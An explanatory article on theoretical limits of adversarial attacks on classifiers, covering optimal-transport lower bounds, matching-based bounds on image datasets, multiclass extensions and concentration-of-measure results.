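# Limits on how far an attacker can degrade a classifier

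## What does it mean to bound an attacker's success against a classifier?

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts mail into wanted and unwanted, a camera in a car sorts road signs by type, and a monitor on a power grid sorts sensor readings into normal operation and trouble. In many such uses, somebody gains when the classifier is wrong and has some way to cause the error. Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, mentions attacks on spam filters from 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute tiny changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it, and the field then grew quickly.

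Vassilev and colleagues also describe a cycle in which researchers publish a defence, test it against fairly weak attacks, and then see a stronger attack break it. Experiments alone can't end this cycle because they cover only the attacks somebody tried, whereas a theorem can cover attacks nobody has thought of yet, if its assumptions hold. The theorems discussed here give lower or upper bounds on the attacker's success. These bounds mean little without a definition of what the attacker may change and what counts as a success.

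### Two classes without an attacker

Take the simplest case, in which each observation is a single number $x$ from class 0 or class 1. Observations from class 0 follow a probability density $f_0$, those from class 1 a density $f_1$, and the classes occur with probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$ (the priors). Any classifier for this problem amounts to a division of the number line into a region $R_0$, where it answers "class 0", and a region $R_1$, where it answers "class 1". Its accuracy is the probability that it is right on unaltered data, which Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, write as

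$$A = p_0\,P(x\in R_0 \mid \text{class 0}) + p_1\,P(x\in R_1 \mid \text{class 1}).$$

The likelihood ratio $L(x)=f_1(x)/f_0(x)$ is how many times more probable an observation is under class 1 than under class 0. The most accurate classifier answers "class 1" wherever $L(x)$ is at least $p_0/p_1$, and "class 0" everywhere else. The reason is short. At any given $x$ the classifier has to commit to one answer, and it loses whatever probability the other class has there, so it does best to lose the smaller of $p_0f_0(x)$ and $p_1f_1(x)$. (Al Makdah and colleagues fold the priors into the ratio itself, so their threshold is 1.)

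Often nobody knows the priors, though. For example, an operator can't say what fraction of next year's sensor readings an attacker will forge. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson dealt with this case in 1933. Suppose a test must choose between "normal" and "attack", and the operator tolerates false alarms (reports of an attack when there is none) with probability at most $\alpha$. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test within that limit detects attacks more often than one that compares the likelihood ratio with a fixed threshold, chosen so that false alarms have probability exactly $\alpha$. The lemma applies when the tester knows both densities, which is a strong condition when the attacker chooses one of them.

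Suppose class 0 is a normal distribution with mean 0 and class 1 is a normal distribution with mean 4, both with variance 1 and equally common. The likelihood ratio of class 1 to class 0 is then $e^{4x-8}$. It equals 1 at $x=2$, halfway between the means, and at $x=3$ the observation is about 55 times as likely under class 1 as under class 0. The best classifier therefore has its boundary at 2. It errs when an observation falls at least two standard deviations from its own class's mean, towards the other class, which happens with probability 2.3%. No rule can have a lower error rate on these data, however much computing power its designer has.

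### How far apart two classes are

That 2.3% depends only on how much the two distributions overlap. Total variation distance measures the overlap directly. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with densities $p$ and $q$,

$$TV(P,Q)=\sup_A\,[P(A)-Q(A)]=\tfrac12\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx,$$

where $A$ ranges over all sets of observations. Read $A$ as the region where a test answers "$P$". Then $P(A)$ is the rate at which the test gives that answer when it is right, $Q(A)$ the rate when it is wrong, and the distance is the widest gap that any test can open between them. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. In the example the best set is everything below 2, which holds 97.7% of class 0 and 2.3% of class 1, so the distance is 0.954. For two equally common classes, Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*,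 give the lowest possible error without an attacker as $\tfrac12(1-TV)$, which returns the 2.3%.

Total variation distance concerns one observation. Anyone who watches a sensor gets thousands, and for that purpose the more useful measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\|Q)=\int p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

The divergence $D(P\|Q)$ is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the observations come from $P$. These logarithms add over independent observations, so the divergence is the average rate at which evidence for $P$ builds up. In the example, the logarithm is $4x-8$ and $x$ averages 4 under class 1, so the divergence is 8. Over ten observations, the total averages 80. The divergence has no upper limit. In general $D(P\|Q)$ differs from $D(Q\|P)$, but they are equal here because the variances are equal.

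### Three attackers

The most studied attacker leaves the classifier alone and changes its inputs one at a time, which Vassilev and colleagues call evasion. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, set this up in a fixed order. An input $x$ arrives with a true label $y$. The attacker sees both and replaces $x$ with some $\tilde x$ from a permitted neighbourhood. The classifier $h$ receives only $\tilde x$ and has to name $y$. Usually the neighbourhood is everything within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is then the attack budget. The attacked error (most papers call it adversarial risk) is the probability that the classifier is wrong when the attacker makes the worst permitted change every time:

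$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{h(\tilde x)\neq y\}\Big].$$

The term in the bracket is 1 if some permitted change produces a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. When the budget is zero, the formula gives the ordinary error.

A different kind of attacker changes the statistics of the data as a whole. In the model of Al Makdah and colleagues, the densities have parameters such as means and variances. An attacker who tampers with the observations in effect changes those parameters, while the classifier keeps its old boundaries. If the attacker raises the mean of class 0 from 0 to 1 in the example, the classifier, with its boundary still at 2, misclassifies 15.9% of class 0 instead of 2.3%, and the overall error rises from 2.3% to 9.1%.

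Pydi and Jog proved that the attackers in the two models do equal damage when one can move each input by at most $\varepsilon$ and the other can replace each class's distribution with any that can be reached without moving any probability mass farther than $\varepsilon$. The equality no longer holds if the budget limits only the average move. Suppose class 0 is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, class 1 is entirely at 0, and the budget is 1/4. If the budget limits every move, the attacker can force an error of at most 25%, because a boundary just above 1/4 still classifies the upper half of class 0 correctly. If it limits only the average, the attacker can halve every class-0 input and spread class 1 evenly over the interval from 0 to 1/2. Each change moves inputs by 1/4 on average and the classes become identical, so the error is 50%. (The pair of distributions is Pydi and Jog's.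 They set the budget at 3/4 and report 37.5% for the attacker with the per-input limit, which must be too low because that budget lets the attacker move every input to 1/2.) Two papers can therefore state the same budget $\varepsilon$ but assume attackers of quite different strength.

A poisoning attacker acts earlier, altering the training data so that the resulting classifier fails on unmodified inputs. The budget is now a number of training examples. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) studies an attacker who replaces some training examples with others that are also correctly labeled. In the running example, suppose the designer doesn't know the densities and puts the boundary midway between the two classes' training averages. Poison that raises the class-0 average by 2 moves the boundary to 3, where the error is 8.0%.

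### What counts as a successful attack

Suppose an attacker turns $x$ into $x'$, and let $c$ be the rule that gives true labels. The classifier now answers $h(x')$, and the question is what to compare that answer with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three choices in the literature:

- the original input's true label, so that success means $h(x')\neq c(x)$ (they call this "corrupted instance");
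- the altered input's true label, so that success means $h(x')\neq c(x')$ ("error region");
- the classifier's own earlier answer, so that success means $h(x')\neq h(x)$ ("prediction change").

The three conditions mostly agree on photographs. A change too small to turn a cat into a dog leaves the true label alone, and if the classifier was also right about the original picture, the three conditions are equivalent. On other kinds of input they can differ completely. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade et al., 2019) uses parity as its example. The inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely, and the true label is whether the number of ones is odd or even. The attacker may flip one bit, which always changes the true label. A classifier that computes parity perfectly therefore gives an answer that is right for the altered string but wrong for the original. The table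 gives the share of inputs on which the attacker succeeds against this classifier and against a useless one that always answers "odd".

| Classifier | Against the original label | Against the altered input's label | Against its own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes parity correctly | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always answers "odd" | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Parity is an extreme case, but Diochnos and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem in ordinary rules that answer "yes" when every feature on a list is present. Suppose the true rule lists 4 features and a learned rule lists those 4 plus 36 irrelevant ones. The learned rule looks robust if errors are judged by the original input's label, because an attacker needs around 20 flips on average to cause one, but at most 5 are needed on average if errors are judged by the altered input's label.

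Both Gourdeau and colleagues and Diochnos and colleagues prefer the altered input's true label, because a perfect classifier then has an attacked error of zero. In practice, the true label of every altered input is usually unknown, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the original label instead. The definition in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) avoids the problem by not counting any change that alters the true label as an attack.

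For overlapping classes such as the two normal distributions, the original label is the only real option. An observation of 2.5 can come from either class, so no rule $c$ exists to label an altered one. The formula for attacked error above therefore uses the original label. This choice also suits sensors, since forging a pressure reading doesn't change the actual pressure, which is what the operator wants to know. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) points out that with the original label, even the best classifier can have a positive attacked error, and that zero attacked error is possible only if the classes lie at least twice the attacker's budget apart.

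### Bounds from below and from above

The unavoidable error is the lowest attacked error that any classifier can reach on given data against an attacker with a given budget. Two quite different arguments narrow down its value.

To bound the attacker's success from below, we choose one attack and show that every classifier has at least a certain error rate against it. In the running example, an attacker with a budget of 1 can add 1 to every class-0 observation and subtract 1 from every class-1 observation. The two classes then follow normal distributions with means 1 and 3, and even the best boundary misclassifies 15.9% of observations, so a designer who knows the exact attack can't do better.

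To bound the unavoidable error from above, it is enough to pick one classifier and limit the error that any permitted attack can cause against it. With the boundary at 2 and a budget of 1, the attacker can cause errors only on class-0 observations above 1 and class-1 observations below 3. Each group makes up 15.9% of its class, so the error cannot exceed 15.9%. This equals the lower bound, so the unavoidable error is exactly 15.9%, a special case of a theorem in the 2019 paper by Pydi and Jog. For general data, the attack that proves the lower bound is harder to guess, but it can be found with optimal transport, the most efficient way to pair up the probability mass of two distributions.

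A certificate is a proof that caps the damage an attacker can do, and it holds only up to a stated budget. The boundary at 2 is the best possible one against a budget of 1, but against a budget of 3 its attacked error is 84.1%, which is worse than the 50% error of a classifier that ignores its input and always answers "class 0".

Wrong assumptions about the attacker also affect the two kinds of bound in opposite ways. These theorems assume an attacker who knows the true label and the classifier and always finds the worst permitted change. Diochnos and colleagues stress that their definitions require only that such a change exists, even if finding it is computationally infeasible. A weaker attacker does less damage, so a certificate still holds, but the error in practice can fall below the "unavoidable" level given by a lower bound. If the real attacker instead exceeds the budget, the lower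 bound still holds but the certificate no longer applies.

### The detector in a cyber-physical system

A cyber-physical system is a physical process measured by sensors and controlled by software, such as a power grid, a car's brakes or a water-treatment plant. The sensors report quantities like voltage or pressure, often over a network. A controller compares these readings with the state the operator wants and sends commands to valves, motors or breakers, which change the process, and the sensors measure the result. A detector runs alongside this loop and uses a model of the process to predict each sensor's next reading. It then computes the residual, which is the difference between the actual reading and the prediction, and raises an alarm if the residual is too large to be ordinary noise.

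The detector is thus a classifier with two classes, normal operation and attack. It faces the trade-off behind the Neyman-Pearson lemma, and it takes readings so often that even a low false-alarm rate produces many alarms. If residuals followed the two normal distributions of the example, with one independent reading per second, a boundary at 2 would produce about 82 false alarms an hour. A boundary at 4 would cut that to about three a day but miss half of the attack readings. Vassilev and colleagues single out anomaly detection because it needs very few misses and very few false alarms, and trying to achieve both leaves the model more open to attack.

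The detector is also at a disadvantage to the spam filter in one respect, because its designer knows less about what an attack will look like. Spam has to contain an advertisement, whereas an intruder who can forge sensor reports has more freedom over the distribution of the "attack" class and may choose one very close to normal operation. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is zero, no detector does better than guessing. The harm such a stealthy attack can still do depends on the dynamics of the controlled process.

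## What is the lowest error any classifier can reach when inputs are attacked?

Suppose an attacker can move one example from each of two classes to the same point. Any classifier gives a single answer at that point, so it gets at most one of the two examples right. If the two classes are equally common, pairing up as many such examples as possible gives the exact lowest error any classifier can reach. Bhagoji and colleagues proved this in 2019, and Pydi and Jog found a simpler proof later that year.

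### Pairing up examples

Suppose eight equally likely examples lie on a line, with class 0 at 0, 1, 4 and 10, and class 1 at 3, 5, 6 and 14. Without an attacker, a classifier can get all eight right. An attacker with a budget of 1 can move each example by up to 1, so it can move two examples to the same point if they are at most 2 apart. Four pairs from opposite classes are that close: 1 and 3, 4 and 3, 4 and 5, and 4 and 6.

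Three of the four pairs include the example at 4, so a single error on that example is enough to account for all three. Errors can be added up only across pairs that have no example in common, and at most two such pairs can be chosen here, for instance 1 with 3 and 4 with 5. The classifier must get at least one example wrong in each, so it is wrong on at least two of the eight examples, or 25%.

One classifier that reaches 25% error gets only the examples at 3 and 4 wrong under attack. It labels every point within 1 of the examples at 0, 1 and 10 as "class 0", and every other point as "class 1". The attacker can't push those three examples out of the "class 0" region or the examples at 5, 6 and 14 into it.

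The two numbers agree for a general reason. In a conflict graph, each vertex is an example, and an edge joins any two examples of opposite classes that the attacker can bring together. A matching is a set of edges that share no vertices. Because every edge runs between the two classes, the König-Egerváry theorem guarantees that the largest matching has exactly as many edges as the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. The matching gives the lower bound on the error, and the set of vertices consists of the examples the classifier should give up. With $n$ examples per class and a largest matching of $k$ pairs, the unavoidable error is therefore exactly $k/(2n)$. If the budget in the example rises to 2, the attacker can pair 0 with 3, 1 with 5, 4 with 6 and 10 with 14. Then $k=4$ and the error is 50%, no better than guessing.

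Pairing examples in an arbitrary order can miss the largest matching. For instance, pairing 3 with 4 first leaves 1, 5 and 6 without partners, and the resulting single pair gives a bound of 12.5%, which is valid but too low. Standard algorithms find the largest matching. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) gives a running time for one of them that grows as $n^{1.5}$ times the average number of conflicts per example, so it can handle thousands of images.

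### The transport theorem

Continuous distributions have no individual examples to pair, so the theorem pairs probability mass instead. A coupling of the two classes is a joint distribution of two inputs, $X_0$ and $X_1$, in which $X_0$ on its own follows the distribution $P_0$ of class 0 and $X_1$ follows the distribution $P_1$ of class 1. Let $N(x)$ be the set of points to which the attacker can move $x$. A pair costs 0 if these sets overlap and 1 if they don't, and the transport cost is the lowest average cost of any coupling:

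$$C_\varepsilon(P_0,P_1)=\min_{\text{couplings}} P\big(N(X_0)\cap N(X_1)=\varnothing\big).$$

Write $R^*_\varepsilon$ for the unavoidable error at budget $\varepsilon$. The theorem is

$$C_\varepsilon(P_0,P_1)=1-2R^*_\varepsilon,\qquad\text{or}\qquad R^*_\varepsilon=\tfrac12\,(1-C_\varepsilon).$$

With a budget of zero, the transport cost is the total variation distance, and the formula reduces to the familiar $\tfrac12(1-TV)$.

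One half of the proof reuses the argument about pairs. If $X_0$ and $X_1$ are drawn from any coupling of the two class distributions, the classifier misclassifies at least one of them whenever the attacker can move both to the same input. Its error rates under attack on the two classes therefore add up to at least the probability of drawing such a pair, and its overall error under attack is half that sum.

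The other half of the proof has to produce a classifier that reaches this error. Kantorovich duality, a general result in optimal transport, turns the search for the minimum-cost coupling into a search for two functions, one per class, whose averages differ as much as the transport costs allow. Bhagoji and colleagues show that functions that take only the values 0 and 1 suffice. Such a pair specifies which inputs a classifier gets right under every permitted attack, and the classifier can be built from these inputs.

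The theorem has several conditions:

- The inputs form a complete, separable metric space, as vectors of real numbers do.
- The set $N(x)$ is closed and never empty, and it doesn't suddenly expand when $x$ changes slightly.
- The two classes are equally common.
- The classifier may be any measurable function. For a narrower family, such as neural networks of a fixed size, the formula is still a lower bound, but perhaps no member of the family reaches it.

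The attacker in the first half of the proof needs to know the true label and both distributions, but not the classifier. It can choose in advance the point where the two inputs in each pair meet, and whatever label the classifier gives that point, half of the paired mass is misclassified. Keeping the classifier secret therefore doesn't lower the unavoidable error.

In their 2022 paper, Pydi and Jog removed the condition on priors by using a version of optimal transport in which the two sides may have different total mass. The unavoidable error is then the largest amount of probability that the attacker can pair up, which never exceeds the prior of the rarer class. If one sensor reading in a hundred comes from an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is wrong only 1% of the time. The overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of such a detector, even though the theorem about it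 is exact.

### Normal distributions

In a variant of the running example, the two classes follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means $-2$ and $2$. For a budget $\varepsilon$ of up to 2, the best coupling comes from the attack used earlier for a budget of 1, which moves each class towards the other by $\varepsilon$. Where the shifted distributions overlap, mass from one class coincides with mass from the other. The transport cost is then the total variation distance between the shifted distributions, and the unavoidable error is $Q(2-\varepsilon)$, where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$.

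| Budget | Transport cost | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.954 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 0.683 | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.383 | 30.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |

The first unit of budget adds 13.6 percentage points to the error and the second adds 34.1, because the attacker reaches the thin tails of the distributions before their dense centres. The error stays at 50% for budgets above 2.

Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the problem in any number of dimensions. Let the classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let the attacker add any vector from $\varepsilon B$, where $B$ is the unit ball of some norm. Then

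$$R^*_\varepsilon=Q(\alpha^*),\qquad \alpha^*=\min_{z\in\varepsilon B}\sqrt{(\mu-z)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)}.$$

Here $z$ is how far the attacker shifts each class towards the other, and $\alpha^*$ is half the remaining distance between the class means, in standard deviations.

The best classifier in this problem is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and checks the sign. Let $z^*$ be the shift that attains the minimum. After this shift the classes are still normal with equal covariance, so the logarithm of their likelihood ratio is a linear function of the input, with weights proportional to $w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z^*)$. The linear classifier with these weights has error $Q(\alpha^*)$ against this attack, and no classifier does better. No other attack raises this classifier's error further. An attack $z$ lowers the weighted sum by $w^\top z$, and no point of $\varepsilon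 B$ has a larger $w^\top z$ than $z^*$, because $z^*$ is the point of $\varepsilon B$ closest to $\mu$, as measured by $\Sigma^{-1}$. The lowest error any classifier can guarantee under attack is therefore $Q(\alpha^*)$.

When the attacker may change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ and the coordinates are independent with variance 1, the best shift in the formula is $z_i=\min(\mu_i,\varepsilon)$ for positive $\mu_i$. The attacker therefore erases any feature with $\mu_i$ no larger than $\varepsilon$. Suppose there is one strong feature with $\mu_i=2$ and a hundred weak ones with $\mu_i=0.2$. Without an attacker, the best classifier has an error of 0.23%. A budget of 0.2 erases all the weak features and reduces the strong one to 1.8, which raises the lowest error any classifier can reach to 3.6%. The classifier that was best without an attacker still relies on the weak features, and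 its error under attack is about 10%, so a designer has to choose between accuracy and robustness. If the attacker's norm instead matches the shape of the noise, as with a Euclidean budget and equal variances in all directions, the same classifier is best at every budget until the classes merge.

Most distributions have no such formula. A rougher bound needs only the Wasserstein distance $W$, the smallest average distance between paired examples over all couplings. In the coupling that achieves it, at most a fraction $W/\varepsilon$ of the pairs can be more than $\varepsilon$ apart, and in every other pair the attacker can move one example onto the other. Dohmatob concludes that the unavoidable error is at least $\tfrac12(1-W/\varepsilon)$. In the running example $W$ is 4, so this bound is uninformative until the budget exceeds 4, although the unavoidable error already reaches 50% at a budget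 of 2.

### What the bound gives for images

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the matching algorithm directly to real images from three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). From each dataset they took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7, which in CIFAR-10 are cats and horses. They computed the Euclidean distance between every image of one class and every image of the other, marked the pairs at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, and found the largest matching among these pairs.

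The threshold of $2\varepsilon$ is right if any two inputs have a point halfway between them, a condition Dohmatob states explicitly. Vectors of real numbers satisfy it, but whole numbers may not. An attacker restricted to whole numbers with a budget of 1.5 can move 0 up no further than 1 and 3 down no further than 2, so it can't make them meet even though they are exactly $2\varepsilon = 3$ apart.

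For comparison, Bhagoji and colleagues trained neural networks on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, and then attacked the networks. Without an attacker, the networks were 99.9% accurate on the two black-and-white datasets and 97% accurate on CIFAR-10. Under attack, their error was above the bound, and the gap widened as the attacker's budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. The real gap may be larger, since a stronger attack could have raised the error further.

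Training stopped converging above a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. A budget of 3.8 is enough to turn about 14 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels from black to white. Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that at these budgets a large share of the attacked images lies close to the boundary. But the bound reaches 50% at a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, so training failed at the smallest budget on the images that are farthest apart. That distance is partly due to image size, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, but overlap between the two classes still can't be the main reason training failed there.

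The bound depends heavily on the choice of norm. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is almost always zero until that amount reaches 0.5. At 0.5 it jumps to 50%, because the attacker can then turn any image into the same uniform grey. For smaller per-pixel changes, the theorem does not rule out a nearly perfect classifier for these images.

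### More than two classes

With three classes, knowing which pairs of examples an attacker can bring together is no longer enough to find the lowest error. If three examples, one from each class, sit at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2, an attacker with a budget of 1 can bring any two of them together, but needs a budget of about 1.15 to bring all three to the centre.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, handle such cases with a linear program. They allow the classifier to randomise its answers. Let $p_v$ be the probability of example $v$, and $q_v$ the probability that the classifier gets $v$ right under the worst attack. If the attacker can bring a set $S$ of examples from different classes to one point, the classifier's probabilities at that point add up to 1, so the values $q_v$ in $S$ add up to at most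 1. Dai and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves any values that satisfy these constraints, which gives

$$R^*_\varepsilon=1-\max_{q\ge 0}\sum_v p_vq_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{v\in S}q_v\le 1\ \text{ for every such } S.$$

For the triangle with equally likely corners, the unavoidable error is zero up to a budget of 1, then 50% until the attacker can reach the centre, and two thirds from there on. (Dai and colleagues present the corresponding formulas as values of the loss, but under their own linear program these are probabilities of a correct answer.) Achieving the 50% requires a classifier that tosses a coin at the points where two classes can meet. At these budgets, a classifier without randomness can get only one corner right, so its error is two thirds. With two classes, randomness never helps, because the König-Egerváry theorem guarantees a best classifier that doesn't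 use it. With more classes, finding the best classifier without randomness is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

The full linear program quickly becomes too large to solve, but leaving out constraints never raises the computed error, so a version limited to pairs or triples still gives a valid lower bound. Dai and colleagues found that these omissions barely affect the bound at small budgets. For all ten classes of CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, they counted 3 million three-example conflicts and 10 million four-example conflicts, and including them didn't change the bound. In problems with only three classes, triples began to matter once the error exceeded 40%.

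The gap between trained networks and the optimum was much wider than with two classes. On planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, adversarial training couldn't get the error much below 60% at a budget where the optimum is close to zero. With all ten classes, the best certified model had an error of 60% at a budget of 1 and 80% at a budget of 2, while the lowest possible error on the dataset was zero at both. Larger networks helped only slightly. The zero optimum is for the training images, and a classifier can reach it by memorising a neighbourhood around every picture. So this set of images doesn't rule out robust classification, but robust classification of new images may still be impossible.

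### Other measures of loss

Designers usually train networks to minimise cross-entropy rather than the error rate. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) asked how low the cross-entropy can go under attack. This changes the objective but not the constraints on $q$. If the attacker can turn two equally likely examples from different classes into the same input, the best classifier assigns each class a probability of one half, and the cross-entropy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Trained networks came closer to the optimal cross-entropy than to the optimal error rate, so training on cross-entropy explains only part of the gap between their error rates and the optimum.

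*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extended the method to many classes and a broad range of convex losses. One family of losses runs from the error rate to the cross-entropy as a parameter $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The loss grows with $\alpha$, so a lower bound on the error rate is also a lower bound on the cross-entropy. That bound is loose, however, giving 0.5 instead of 0.69 for the two examples, and 0.67 instead of 1.10 for three classes that the attacker can make identical.

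A test of the method used 200 MNIST images, 50 each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. As with the error rate, ignoring conflicts among larger groups of classes made little difference when the attacker's budget was small. The solver didn't always finish for the cross-entropy when the attacker could change every pixel by a large amount. In such cases, an intermediate $\alpha$ can still give a better bound than the error rate does.

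### From a sample to the population

These image bounds are all exact for a particular set of images. A designer usually wants to know the unavoidable error for the population the images came from, and the sample's value is, on average, too low. This is because the best classifier for a given sample does at least as well on that sample as the best classifier for the population, whose average error over many samples is the true unavoidable error.

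The unavoidable error of a sample can differ greatly from that of the population. If we draw 2,000 numbers from each class of the running example and set the budget to zero, no two draws coincide, so the largest matching is empty and the sample's unavoidable error is zero, although the true value is 2.3%. The same problem arises with positive budgets in spaces with many dimensions, because sampled points tend to be far apart even when the distributions overlap. Dohmatob points out that the number of samples needed to estimate the population's value can grow exponentially with the dimension. To fill in the space between the images, Pydi and Jog also computed bounds for mixtures of normal distributions centred on them, but these bounds depend on the width chosen for each distribution.

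A sample is unlikely to overestimate the population's unavoidable error by much. Replacing one of $n$ independent examples changes the sample's unavoidable error by at most $1/n$, so by McDiarmid's inequality it rarely lies far above its own average. With 4,000 examples, the population's unavoidable error is, with 95% confidence, at least the sample's value minus 2 percentage points. A large bound computed from a sample is therefore good evidence that the problem is hard, though a bound of zero is weak evidence that it is easy.

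Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, describe the random variation more precisely with two central limit theorems. In the first, let $\hat R_n$ be the lowest risk that any classifier can reach on $n$ random examples under attack. Then

$$\sqrt n\,\big(\hat R_n-\mathbb E\hat R_n\big)\to\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ comes from the dual problem's solution, which assigns each example a contribution to the best achievable accuracy. These contributions lie between 0 and 1, so with 4,000 examples the standard deviation of $\hat R_n$ is at most about 0.8 percentage points, whatever the dimension. But the theorem describes how the estimate varies around its own average, which may differ from the population's value. A bound can therefore vary very little between samples and still be much too low.

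The second theorem centres the estimate on the population's value, but it applies to a modified problem in which random noise is first added to every input, in both the sample and the population. Both theorems also require the dual problem to have a unique solution. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes if both distributions have densities and connected supports, except in a degenerate case where the attacker's best plan pairs up all the mass.

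Neither theorem covers the fixed budget of the image experiments. Kim and Kwon require a penalty that increases smoothly with the size of the attacker's change, such as $(d/\varepsilon)^p$ for a move of distance $d$, with $p>1$. They show what goes wrong under a fixed budget with three equally likely examples, one per class, that lie just close enough for the attacker to move them all to one point. The unavoidable error is then two thirds. If one example moves even slightly farther away, the attacker can no longer bring it together with either of the others, and the error drops to one third. The smooth penalty approaches the fixed budget as $p$ grows, but the theorems hold only for finite $p$.

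## Does high-dimensional data make successful attacks unavoidable?

The matching bound requires examples, and in thousands of dimensions it tends to come out too low. Other theorems avoid the need for examples by using concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that is not tiny. If that set consists of the inputs a classifier gets wrong, a small change can turn almost any input into an error. Several papers from 2018 concluded that successful attacks on such data are inevitable. The proofs are correct, but natural images are spread through their space far less evenly than the theorems require.

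### Why a small error region is close to almost everything

Suppose each input has $n$ independent coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a classifier is wrong exactly where the first coordinate is below $-2.33$. This error region has probability 1%. An input's distance from it depends only on the first coordinate, which exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time, however large $n$ is. An attacker who can move each input a distance of 4.65 can therefore push 99% of inputs into the region. A typical input has length $\sqrt n$, which is about 55 in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. A distance of 4.65 is only about 8% of that length.

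An error region with a single flat side, called a half-space, is actually the best case for the defender. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which dates from the 1970s, no set of the same probability grows more slowly when enlarged. Write $A_b$ for the set of points within distance $b$ of $A$, and $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Then

$$\mu(A_b)\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu(A))+b\big).$$

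A 1% error region of any shape thus grows to at least 9% at distance 1, 37% at distance 2, 75% at distance 3 and 99% at distance 4.65. Better training helps little, since cutting the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%, only raises the budget the attacker needs to reach 99% from 4.65 to 6.05.

Few spaces have such an exact inequality, but Mahloujifar and colleagues showed in 2018 that a cruder fact is enough. Take any set that holds at least half the probability, enlarge it by $b$, and look at how much probability is still outside. The concentration function $\alpha(b)$ is the largest value this remainder can have. Their theorem concerns a classifier with error rate $e$ on unaltered inputs:

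$$\text{if } e>\alpha(b_1),\ \text{ then the attacked error at budget } b_1+b_2 \text{ is at least } 1-\alpha(b_2).$$

The proof enlarges the error region $E$ twice, first by $b_1$ and then by $b_2$. Suppose the first enlargement covered at most half the space. The uncovered part $S$ would then have probability at least one half, so enlarging $S$ by $b_1$ would cover at least $1-\alpha(b_1)$, which is more than $1-e$. The remainder would have probability less than $e$, too little to contain all of $E$, so some point of $E$ would lie within $b_1$ of a point of $S$. The first enlargement would then cover that point of $S$, which is a contradiction. The first enlargement therefore covers more than half the space, and by the definition of $\alpha$, enlarging it by a further $b_2$ leaves at most $\alpha(b_2)$ uncovered.

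For the normal distribution, $\alpha(b)=1-\Phi(b)$. With a 1% error region, each enlargement requires a distance of 2.33. The total is again 4.65, so the cruder argument gives an equally strong bound here.

To apply the theorem to another space, one needs only an upper bound on $\alpha$. Many spaces belong to what mathematicians call normal Lévy families. In these, once distances are scaled so that two typical points are about 1 apart, $\alpha(b)\le k_1e^{-k_2nb^2}$ with constants that don't depend on the dimension $n$. Any budget above

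$$\frac{\sqrt{\ln(k_1/e)}+\sqrt{\ln(k_1/\gamma)}}{\sqrt{k_2\,n}}$$

then raises the error from $e$ to at least $1-\gamma$, and this budget shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. (The published theorem puts both logarithms under one root, which gives a smaller budget than its proof supports.)

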